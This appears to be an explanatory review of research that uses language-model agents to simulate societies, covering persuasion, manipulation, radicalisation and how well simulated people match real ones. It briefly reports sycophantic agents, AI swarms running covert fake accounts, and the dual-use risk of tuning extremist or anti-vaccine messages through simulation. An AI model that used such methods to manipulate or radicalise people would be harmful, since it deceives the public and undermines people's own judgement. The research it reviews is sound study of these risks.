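# Modelling social behaviour with language-model agents: benefits, and the risks of manipulation and radicalisation

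## What are simulated people, and what do persuasion, manipulation and radicalisation mean?

Simulated people are computer programs that stand in for humans in studies of social behaviour. In recent years researchers have built them from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous collections of text and produce text. A researcher can give such a program a name, an age and a set of opinions, place it in a virtual town or an imitation of a social network, and watch how it interacts with other simulated people. Researchers usually want to learn how opinions spread, why groups follow a few of their members, and what pushes people towards extremes. The same technology can also be used to try to change real people's minds, so the study of simulated people overlaps with the study of propaganda, manipulation and radicalisation.

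### Models that run on rules

Agent-based modelling is older than language models. A researcher writes rules for many simulated individuals, lets them interact and observes how the group behaves. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, list the basic components: agents with their own attributes and ways of deciding, an environment, and the interactions between them.

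A famous example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) adapts an idea from Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people, one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

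Suppose someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1. The first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The crowd's average threshold has moved from 49.5 to 49.51.

Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). For example, if 60% of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is the share whose threshold is 60% or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

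Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what a crowd's members wanted from what the crowd did. A newspaper would call the first crowd radicals and the second a group of solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. The outcome also depends on the exact form of the rule. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let each person make occasional mistakes, joining too early or holding back, and found that much of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone who joins early by chance can fill the gap at which the riot would otherwise have stalled.

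### What a language model changes

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions, with a memory and an environment to act in. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that assembles the model's instructions, keeps its records and calls it again after each action. A simulated person is an LLM agent instructed to behave as a particular human or type of human. Its persona is the description it works from (age, politics, history and so on), and its underlying model is the language model that runs it.

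*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens at each step. The program combines four pieces of text: the persona, the agent's memory, the current task, and any messages from other agents. The model assigns probabilities to possible replies, and the program samples one. Suppose the persona is a 52-year-old nurse who distrusts newspapers. Her memory includes a quarrel with a neighbour, the task is to decide whether to share a post, and three friends have already shared it. The model may produce a decision to share, with a sentence of explanation. Running the same step again may produce a decision not to share.

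Granovetter could change a person's threshold from 1 to 2, but this process has no number for how much the nurse distrusts newspapers. A researcher working with LLM agents can only rewrite the text that goes in and question the agent about its views afterwards. Chen and colleagues, for example, wanted some agents that would never change their minds. Older models have a setting for stubbornness, but these researchers had to write an instruction telling the agents not to change their stance. To find out what the other agents believed, they asked them for ratings on seven-point scales. They also point out that researchers have to run the simulation to learn the result, whereas with thresholds they can calculate it beforehand.

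LLM agents can do things for which nobody wrote a rule. Agents in the older models followed hand-coded rules and exchanged abstract signals, whereas LLM agents can gossip, misunderstand one another and negotiate in ordinary language, and a researcher can read every word. But LLM agents are also fragile in a new way, as van Duijn and colleagues explain. A single word in a persona can change how an agent acts. Granovetter's crowd was just as sensitive to one small change, but the reason was visible in the list of thresholds. LLM agents also create a problem that rule-based models never had, because when a society of them settles on a norm, the norm may have developed through their interactions or the model may have retrieved it from its training text.

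*From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts simulations into those of individuals, where an agent might answer a survey on its own, those of small groups working on a set task, and those of whole societies.

### A town of 25 and a network of a million

The best-known early simulated society is Smallville, a virtual town of 25 agents described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Each agent began as a one-paragraph description of its occupation and some relationships. The program then logged everything the agent saw and did. Because the log soon grew too long to give to the model in full, the program scored each memory for how recently the agent had used it, how important it was and how relevant it was to the present moment, and passed on only the highest-scoring memories. The model rated importance from 1 to 10, giving cleaning a room a 2 and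 asking someone on a date an 8. Two or three times a day, the agent also drew broader conclusions from its recent memories, and the program added these to the log along with the agent's plans.

The researchers then told one character, Isabella, that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. After two days of game time, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 she had invited turned up. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

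The study tested whether the characters' behaviour was believable. A hundred people ranked answers that the characters gave in interviews, and they preferred the full system to versions without some or all of the memory functions. Believability is an easier standard than accuracy, so this result doesn't show how closely such agents match real people. The agents were also too agreeable, which matters for any study of influence. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even when it didn't suit her, and over time she took on other characters' interests. If agents like these change their minds in an experiment, the cause might be their agreeableness rather than persuasion.

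Smallville was small and had no social media. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, built a simulator that imitates X or Reddit and can hold up to a million agents. A database stores the users, posts and follower lists, and a recommendation system selects the posts each agent sees. The Reddit version ranks posts with a formula that Reddit once published. Under this formula, a well-liked post needs ten times the net votes to rank level with one posted twelve and a half hours later. Each agent can take up to 21 actions, such as posting, following, muting or doing nothing, and a timetable gives the probability that it is active in each hour.

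The largest run had 196 core agents with many followers and a million ordinary ones, and took 24 high-end processors up to a week. Ordinary agents each had a 1% chance of becoming active at each of the 60 time steps. At that rate, more than half of them would never have become active, so the number of agents is a better measure of the network's size than of how much behaviour was simulated.

One of the smaller OASIS experiments shows how researchers can study opinion in agents that have no belief variable. The 196 core agents discussed whether a writer called Halen should risk everything on a great novel or keep writing safe, ordinary ones. All of them started with instructions to be cautious. Every ten steps, the researchers gave each agent a questionnaire asking for its advice to Halen, and a second language model compared the answers with those from the start. The advice grew more cautious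 as the discussion went on, and the shift was larger when the underlying model had its safety training removed. Yang and colleagues call this group polarisation, in which people with similar views move to more extreme versions of those views after talking together.

### Two roles for an agent

In all these cases the agent stands in for a person, and what matters is whether it behaves as that person would. An agent can also act on people, as when a chatbot argues with a voter about immigration. The chatbot does not represent anyone, and what matters is its effect on the voter. An influencer agent is an LLM agent instructed to change the beliefs of a person or another agent.

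The two roles call for different evidence. A poor stand-in might still be a very good persuader, since writing a convincing message does not require behaving like its reader. But the roles rely on much the same technology. A program that writes posts for a simulated network needs little more than a real account to write them for a real one. A single experiment can also involve both roles, as when Chen and colleagues had influencer agents try to sway simulated people. Park and colleagues recognised the connection early, naming tailored persuasion as a risk of their simulated townspeople and recommending that logs be kept of what such agents do.

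### The vocabulary of influence

Persuasion means changing a belief or an action through communication, whether honest or dishonest. A shop assistant who talks a customer into buying a coat has persuaded the customer. Taking the customer's money at knifepoint would be coercion. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. The assistant manipulates the customer by saying that this is the last coat when there are twenty more in the storeroom. By these definitions, a manipulative message is one kind of persuasion. Many writers instead reserve "persuasion" for honest appeals to reason, which makes it the opposite of manipulation, so two studies of "AI persuasion" may be about different things.

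Scholars disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) begins by describing manipulation as getting someone to do what they were not at first inclined to do, which is broad enough to include honest argument. Narrowing that description is difficult. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to choose one option over another. He might nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her know that he will sulk if she chooses the other option. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, though the entry adds that perhaps not everyone will agree about every tactic it lists.

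Philosophers have looked for the feature that such tactics share, but each proposal has met objections. Manipulation is not always hidden, since Irving's sulking only works if Tonya knows about it. It does not always bypass reason either. A candidate who drops biblical phrases into speeches so that religious voters will take him for one of their own is relying on them to draw an inference. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophy paper, describes the trickery account as the most influential but rejects it too. On that account, manipulation is an attempt to make people believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks they should not. A harder case is a doctor who sincerely believes in a treatment and leaves out the one study that might make a patient hesitate. Everything the doctor says is true, and the patient may even be better off, but the patient has not had a fair chance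 to decide.

The trickery account depends on what the manipulator thinks, which makes it awkward to apply to a language model. European law avoids this problem because the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban has applied since February 2025, and Radel-Cormann, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines do not treat AI-personalised advertising as inherently manipulative, provided that it uses no subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. This is sensible, but the test still relies on the disputed word "manipulative". In research, a measured change of opinion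 is evidence of persuasion, but calling it manipulation requires looking at how the messages worked.

Indoctrination is the sustained teaching of a doctrine in a way that keeps people from questioning it. It differs from education less in what is taught than in how doubt is treated. A teacher can explain a religion's creed and assign its critics' work as reading, whereas a group that teaches the same creed and cuts members off from anyone who disagrees is indoctrinating them.

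Radicalisation is a process by which beliefs grow more extreme, often with growing acceptance of violence. Researchers disagree about whether extreme belief is enough or whether the person must also approve of violence. A man who begins by complaining about a tax and a year later thinks tax collectors deserve to be shot has radicalised on either view, even if nobody indoctrinated him. The agents who grew more cautious about Halen's novel had polarised, but it would be odd to call them radicals. Chen and colleagues use "extremist" in a broad sense, for any agent that stays permanently at one end of a scale, including one that always refuses to cooperate in a two-player game.

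An influence operation is an organised campaign, usually covert, to shift public opinion or behaviour. A government runs one if it pays for hundreds of fake accounts that pose as local residents and praise a political party, whereas a party that buys advertisements under its own name is campaigning. If AI runs the accounts and they coordinate and adapt to the responses they get, researchers call them an AI swarm.

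Research or tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A simulation of how extremists sway a group is dual-use, but a kit for creating fake accounts in bulk hardly qualifies because it has few honest uses. Chen and colleagues present their simulation as a way to test how resilient simulated societies are, and warn that similar methods could help someone refine extremist prompts or find where in a network those prompts would have the most effect.

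## Why study society with simulated people?

Research on people is slow and expensive. To test whether a message makes parents more willing to vaccinate their children, a team has to write the message, get ethical approval, recruit and pay a few thousand participants, and wait for their answers. If the message doesn't work, the team has spent most of that money on one negative result. Simulated people answer quickly, and the only cost is running the language model. Researchers can also put them in situations that would be unethical or impossible to create for real people.

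How useful simulated people's answers are depends on what the researcher wants to do with them. A forecast of how many voters will back a new tax has to be accurate, but a guess about why some of them might object only has to be worth checking. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, base their case mainly on the second kind of use. They argue that researchers can already use simulations cautiously for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive. They expect wider use as models improve, and they think researchers can fix the known faults, such as a tendency to give answers that please the user.

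### Choosing which experiments to run

A team that has twenty possible messages but can afford to test only three usually relies on its own judgement to choose them. A simulation could help if it can tell strong messages from weak ones. The largest test of this is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, all of which the original researchers had registered in advance. Registration makes it harder to adjust an analysis afterwards to get a better result.

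Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a description of an imaginary American, the material that real participants had seen, and the question they had answered. They repeated this for many imaginary people in each condition of each experiment. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers in the two conditions being compared. For example, if simulated people who read an argument for a carbon tax rate the tax 3.4 out of 5 on average, and those who did not read it rate it 3.1, the argument's predicted effect is 0.3 points.

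The 70 experiments contained 476 such effects, measured on 105,165 people. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters. The predictions therefore account for about 72% of the variation in real effects, which is the square of the correlation.

Memorisation of published results does not explain GPT-4's accuracy. Hewitt and colleagues tested it separately on studies that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in its training data, and the correlation for these was 0.90. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and the correlation again held up for studies that became public after the training data ended. Researchers will find this check harder to repeat with newer models. As Miller (2025) explains in *Social Science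 Moves In Silico*, these models have trained on more recent studies and some can search the web, so a fair test may need an archive of experiments that have never been online.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects, putting them at around twice their real size, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the *Nature* paper. This error doesn't affect the correlation, which stays the same when every prediction is doubled. It hardly matters to a team choosing three messages out of twenty, since the ranking also stays the same, but it matters a great deal when deciding how many people to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), an experiment needs about 400 people in each group, compared with about 100 for an effect of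 0.4. A team that trusted a simulated 0.4 when the truth was 0.2 would recruit 100 per group and miss the real effect about seven times in ten.

The *Nature* paper also includes a harder test on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This result bears most directly on choosing among candidates, because a megastudy poses the same problem as the twenty messages. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone, which suggests using simulations to supplement human judgement. The same ability could help someone choose the most damaging message, and the researchers tested this danger with posts meant to discourage vaccination.

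Simulated answers can also make a human study cheaper without replacing it. Miller describes a design by David Broska, a sociologist at Stanford, that uses a technique called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form the calculation is:

estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

Researchers can survey a large simulated sample, then correct the result using a smaller group of real people, each of whom also has a simulated counterpart. Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Among 500 real people, 52% support it, but 61% of their simulated counterparts do. The simulation was 9 points too high for this group, so the corrected estimate is 51%. The correction removes the model's bias. The gain in precision depends on how closely simulated answers follow real ones, so Broska begins with a small pilot that runs the same experiment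 on people and on a model.

Some researchers want simulations to suggest ideas as well as test them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, built a system that takes a research question in plain language, designs a simulation, runs it and drafts a report. It can simulate 100,000 agents, and a round with that many takes just under an hour. One study used a public goods game, in which players choose how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone, to test whether followers respond to how much a leader contributes or to the leader's intentions. In the simulation, the amount mattered most, and forced contributions had a larger effect than voluntary ones. The researchers then ran the experiment with 120 people, and the results across conditions correlated with the simulated ones at 0.915.

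Another of their studies is less persuasive. They placed 100 agents on a grid, gave each a set of cultural tastes and found that neighbours grew more alike while the population as a whole stayed divided. The political scientist Robert Axelrod's theory of cultural change predicts this result, but the simulation had a central assumption of that theory built in, that similar neighbours are more likely to interact. The public goods study is better evidence because people's behaviour could have contradicted its results.

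### Individuals rather than types

Averages are enough for choosing a message, but not for studying how a particular mix of people would react to one another or why two women of the same age, income and party disagree. If the description of a simulated person includes only that she is 40, Hispanic and a Democrat, the model has little to work with except generalizations about such people.

Joon Sung Park, who led the work on Smallville, tried to solve this by basing agents on real people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, races, regions and political views. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, beginning with their life story and using questions that sociologists had written for another project. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. For each question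 put to an agent, the program gave a language model the person's whole transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

Participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and answered them again two weeks later. On average, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers, and the agents matched 68.85% of the original answers. The researchers divided the second figure by the first to get a normalised accuracy of 0.85. This is reasonable because a simulation can't be expected to reproduce answers that the person would not repeat. However, the headline that the agents were "85% as accurate" as the people themselves is easy to misread, because the agents got almost one answer in three wrong. Random guessing would have got about 27% right.

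Simpler agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and agents that worked from a short paragraph the person had written scored 0.70. The two-hour interviews therefore added about 0.14 to the score, but most of the agents' accuracy was possible without them.

The team has since revised the study as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. Agents based on interviews alone matched 69.4% of the survey answers, hardly more than in 2024, so the better model helped less than one might expect. Adding each person's answers to other surveys raised the match by about three percentage points. The original version had concluded that interviews were more effective than surveys for building agents, but in the revision the two did equally well.

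In the revision, Park and colleagues also tested more directly whether the agents represent specific individuals. They compared each agent with the real person and with a generic simulation given no information about any individual. Agents built from demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time, so they were closer to a generic respondent than to the person they represented. Agents built from both interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, so they did capture something personal. Some of this was simple retrieval, because the interviews contained the answers to about one survey question in ten. For about four in ten more, the model could infer the answer from the interview. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that she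 probably has no supervisor at work.

Knowing a person's life story did not help much in predicting what they did when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as one where they decided how much of a sum to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, while guessing the average choice for everybody would have been off by 0.28. People may describe themselves in an interview as more generous than they are, or act differently when they have something to lose.

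An agent that represents one real person is useful only if it predicts that person accurately, so this benefit depends on prediction far more than message-testing does. Other recent findings are discouraging. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins (simulations of particular individuals) did not yet reproduce those individuals' views. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

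Cost is another drawback. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in all. They recommend the method mainly where researchers will use the same agents for many purposes. But shorter interviews might be enough. When they deleted 80% of each transcript at random, the agents' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

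### Changing a whole platform

Outside researchers can seldom test the common belief that social media would do less harm if its feeds worked differently. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) explains why. Researchers can write a browser extension that reorders what users see, but this takes money, technical skill and volunteers. They can also work with a platform, as some have done to test feeds that show the newest posts first, but platforms have become less willing to give researchers access.

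Even a successful trial of a new feed with a few thousand volunteers can't show what would happen if everyone switched, because most of the posts the volunteers see still come from people writing for the old feed. To study how a change for everyone would affect what people post and whom they follow, a researcher needs a whole network to experiment on. Other experiments would be unethical with real people. Nobody should plant committed extremists in a real community to see how many members they win over, but Chen and colleagues could do much the same in a society of agents.

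Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a very simple social media platform for language-model agents. Each agent had its own persona and could post, repost and follow others. The resulting network of followers had three problems that researchers often attribute to real platforms. Agents mostly followed others like themselves, forming echo chambers. A small elite received most of the attention. Politically extreme agents had more than their share of influence. Larooij and Törnberg call this last effect a social media prism because it distorts users' view of public opinion.

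The researchers then tested six changes to the platform that others had proposed as remedies. One was a "bridging" algorithm, which favours posts that appeal to people on different sides of a political divide, and another hid engagement metrics such as the number of likes. The improvements were modest at best, and some changes made things worse. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but gave extreme content more prominence. Larooij and Törnberg suspect that the problems start with how networks grow. Posts that provoke a reaction get reposted, reposts bring the original posters new followers, and those followers see and repost more of the same, whatever the order of the feed.

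This result would need much more support before it could be used to predict what would happen on X or Facebook. A simulation can produce echo chambers for reasons unrelated to why they form among people, and here too the model may be drawing on its training text. The result is still valuable as a hypothesis. It gives anyone who tests a chronological feed on real users a reason to measure the reach of extreme posts as well as how evenly attention is spread, and it shows reformers that a fix for one problem may worsen another. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* uses simulation similarly, comparing several remedies in a controlled setting before any is tested on people.

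### Rehearsing a policy

Governments usually learn how the public feels about a policy from surveys, which record opinion on the day people answer. Surveys are less useful for predicting how opinion might change over the following years, as neighbours change their minds and newspapers report on the costs. Researchers have tried to study these changes with simulated populations. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), in which simulated adults with different skill levels assess Canada's national AI strategy, lists earlier examples, including a simulation of universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents and another of ways to reduce vaccine hesitancy.

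In *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026) rehearsed how German support for the European Union's planned phase-out of new combustion-engine cars might develop. They surveyed German adults in the summer of 2025 and turned 514 of them into agents. Each agent had 57 attributes, on topics such as income, politics, driving habits and worries about the climate. It also started from the person's real answer, on a scale from 1 to 6, when asked how willing they would be to vote for a party that backed the phase-out.

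The simulation ran for 16 rounds, each representing three months. In every round, the program gave each agent the current level of support for the policy in its state and nationwide, along with its own last two answers, and asked the question again. The new answers became the polling figures for the next round. In a second version, the researchers also introduced ten events, some favourable to the policy and some not.

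One agent began with a neutral 3 and rose to 5 after several events that favoured the phase-out. In the simulated first quarter of 2027, it learned of media reports that poorer and more remote households might bear an unfair share of the costs, and it returned to neutral. It explained that it still liked the idea but not a strict ban that ignored those households. A minister's adviser could use this to identify an objection that might grow over time and a group of people worth interviewing about it, even if the simulation gets the level of support wrong.

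The level of support is much harder to believe. In the version without events, many agents moved from the middle of the scale towards the maximum of 6, although nothing had happened to persuade them except the polls. The polls may partly explain this, since each rise in support was reported in the next round and could push other agents upwards, much as each new rioter in Granovetter's crowd encourages the next. The agreeableness that Park's team noticed in Smallville may also contribute.

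The language and wording of the prompts also affected the results. When each person's views were summarised neutrally, most agents from the middle of the scale ended at 6 with German prompts, but spread out between 4 and 6 with English ones. One agent kept the maximum rating throughout when the English summary emphasised the environment, but fell to 4 in the third round when the summary was neutral. German voters' opinions don't depend on the language of a researcher's prompt, so a government that wanted a forecast would have to know which version, if any, to believe. The simulated period runs to the end of 2028, which leaves time to test the forecasts by asking the same 514 people the same question again.

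## How closely do simulated people match real ones?

Simulations can predict average human responses well, as GPT-4 did with the effects of survey experiments. But a study of influence also needs simulated people who differ from one another, hold their views about as firmly as real people do, and are persuaded by the same kinds of argument. Researchers have compared simulated and real people on each of these points and found a much weaker match.

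### Five kinds of error

Anthis and colleagues are optimistic about simulations, but name five problems that researchers still have to solve: too little variety, bias, sycophancy, "alienness" and poor generalisation.

Language models' choices vary less than people's in a simple game. Each player picks a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 if the number is one below the opponent's. Someone who expects the opponent to pick 20 should pick 19, someone who expects 19 should pick 18, and so on. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but language models almost always choose 19 or 20.

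A language model learns by predicting text, which rewards common continuations over rare ones, so it tends to give the typical answer even when the persona is unusual. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this the "average persona" in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. Even when the average answer is right, the missing variation can change the outcome. If everyone in Granovetter's crowd of 100 waited for 50 others to riot before joining in, the average threshold would hardly differ from the original 49.5, but nobody would start the riot.

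Bias here means systematic error about particular groups, and removing a stereotype can increase it. About 90% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were men in 2024, so a model trained to portray half of them as women would be less accurate. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) measured a different bias by having eight models invent people with social roles. Professionals made up 27% to 62% of the invented people, depending on the model, compared with 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations are 40% of the world's workers, but they made up at most 6.4% of the people any model invented. Professionals are also overrepresented in books, accounting for 52% of the mentions of occupations in a large Google collection.

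Researchers can avoid this error by taking their personas from a census. But a census gives only the number of farm workers to include, not their opinions, so the model has to fill those in from its training text. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this reduces the variety within some groups more than others. Educated city dwellers in Western countries, who appear often in English text online, keep more of their variety when simulated. Members of less documented groups, such as traditional rural communities outside the West, tend to be given the model's default views. Pushing a model hard to give less average answers can produce caricatures. This is especially difficult for research on extremism, because the people it studies are unusual members of their groups.

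Sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily, comes largely from the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. People rate the model's answers during this training and often prefer agreeable ones. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) looked for over-agreement between agents. The researchers surveyed each agent alone about a topic such as taxes or remote work, then paired agents for a conversation. Another language model scored each pair's agreement from 1 to 5. Agents with opposite views mostly disagreed, as they should. But when the researchers told both members of such a pair to take a firm stance, agreement rose by 0.20 points. The effect is small, but the instruction should have lowered agreement.

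Anthis and colleagues call it "alienness" when a model produces human-looking results by non-human means. In an experiment by Mooney and colleagues, agents agreed less as their views moved further apart, which looks human. But pairs that both liked something scored 4.8 for agreement, while pairs that both disliked something scored only 2.6, even though people can bond as easily over a shared dislike as over a shared enthusiasm. These figures come from one fairly small model, Gemma-3-12B, and the judge may have mistaken some joint complaining for disagreement. However, Mooney and colleagues tested nine small open models, and at most one passed each of the more demanding tests.

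Generalisation means staying accurate in situations that researchers have not already studied. Most tests of simulations use familiar questions and well-studied populations, where the models have plenty of text to draw on. Even GPT-4's success in predicting the results of survey experiments is weak evidence that it can predict surprising ones. Ordinary people guessing the same results scored 0.84 on a correlation adjusted for measurement error, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4, and Hewitt's team did not report how GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to guess.

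Changing the model or the set-up can also reverse a finding. Wu and colleagues compare two studies of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In one study, language models kept cooperating with partners who betrayed them up to 30% of the time. In the other, models never cooperated again after a betrayal.

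### From individuals to crowds

A simulation could model individuals accurately and still get the crowd's behaviour wrong. In Granovetter's crowd, an error in one person's threshold would be enough to make a simulation miss the riot.

Taillandier and colleagues describe how small errors can grow as they spread through a simulated society. The size of an initial error could be measured as the share of agents' memories that are false, and its effect as how far the society has strayed from an error-free run by some later time. Doubling the initial error doubles the effect if the effect is proportional to the error, and quadruples it if the effect is proportional to the square of the error.

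In the other, the agents converge on the underlying model's default opinion. The researchers propose measuring this with an index:

homogenisation = 1 − (variance of opinions now ÷ variance of opinions at the start)

The index is 0.75 if the variance of agents' ratings falls from 4 to 1, and 1 when all the agents agree. Convergence is harder to notice than growing error because runs that all end in the same place look reliable. Nobody has yet shown how well these measures work, and the paper only proposes them for future experiments.

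Agents seem to follow one another more than people do. The review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) cites a test of the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike on a comment leads others to react the same way. Agents in OASIS, the simulated social network, showed this effect more strongly than humans did.

Bian and colleagues studied convergence in conversation. They put agents run by eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models into chatrooms, gave each a social role and a topic, and let them take turns. They compared about 179,000 of the agents' messages with about 320,000 written by people. They measured the agents' occupations, how similar the messages were in meaning, how long early topics lasted, how positive the tone was and what kinds of words appeared.

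The agents repeated one another more than real people did and stayed on early topics longer. In one example, an agent mentioned a park in the first message, and the others kept talking about the park and picnics instead of suggesting other places. The agents' messages were also more cheerful and contained fewer words of disagreement or negation. Bian and colleagues call the result a "Utopian" society.

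The researchers traced part of the models' cheerfulness to training. In two large collections of human ratings of the kind developers use to train chatbots, the answers people preferred were more positive than the ones they rejected. Two models designed to reason before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive, and on one of the two human datasets o3's tone did not differ measurably from people's. Newer reasoning models may therefore have less of this problem.

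The researchers also varied the chatroom's size from 2 to 32 agents. Beyond four participants, different agents' messages grew more alike, and beyond five the tone became steadily more positive. This part of the study used only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had no human groups of the same size for comparison. All the human messages came from conversations between pairs of paid strangers, who had little reason to quarrel, so the gap between simulated chat and a real political argument could well be larger.

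### Do simulated people change their minds as humans do?

A simulation of propaganda or radicalisation depends above all on whether its agents are persuaded by the arguments that persuade people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) is the most direct test of this so far. It uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Records like this, which pair real arguments with each listener's own report of whether they worked, are rare.

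The researchers found 2,262 posts where a single reply had earned a delta without further discussion. They matched each successful reply with an unsuccessful one to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. Eight language models judged every reply separately. The researchers told each model that it had written the original post, showed it the reply, and asked whether its view had changed.

Since half of the replies had worked, flipping a coin would give the right answer 50% of the time. The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time. The paper reports this as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

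κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, scored (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.178, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.079.

A human stranger might not have done much better than the models, which knew nothing about the poster except the post. The researchers did not test this by asking people to make the same guesses. Some of the error must come from the difficulty of predicting an individual, but it can't all be random, because the models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the posters. They seem to share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's.

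They also differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of all replies and GLM-4.7 about a third, when the true figure was half. A researcher running a propaganda experiment could therefore conclude that the public is gullible if they used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, or stubborn if they used GLM-4.7.

To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers estimated how features of the post and the reply related to success. In the table, a number above 1 means the feature was associated with more changes of mind, and a number below 1 means fewer.

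| Feature | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 (no clear effect) | 1.16 |
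| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

People and models both responded to long replies with links. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in something new, while the models responded more to replies that stayed close to the original post. Someone who used these models to choose between two arguments might pick the one that real people find less persuasive. The paper also reports that models are more responsive to formatting such as bullet points, but the evidence is weak, since the figures were almost identical (1.06 for people and 1.05 for models).

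Emotion had less effect on the models than on people. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals changed 42% of people's minds, but the models accepted 24% of them on average. Only about 60 replies were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The models gave more weight to credibility, such as a claim of personal experience or expertise. Replies that combined credibility with reasoning and emotion persuaded 57% of people and 66% of models, based on about 900 replies. Propaganda often works through fear and anger, so a simulated public might make it look weaker than it is. Whether the argument was about facts, values or policy made no measurable difference to how well the models matched people.

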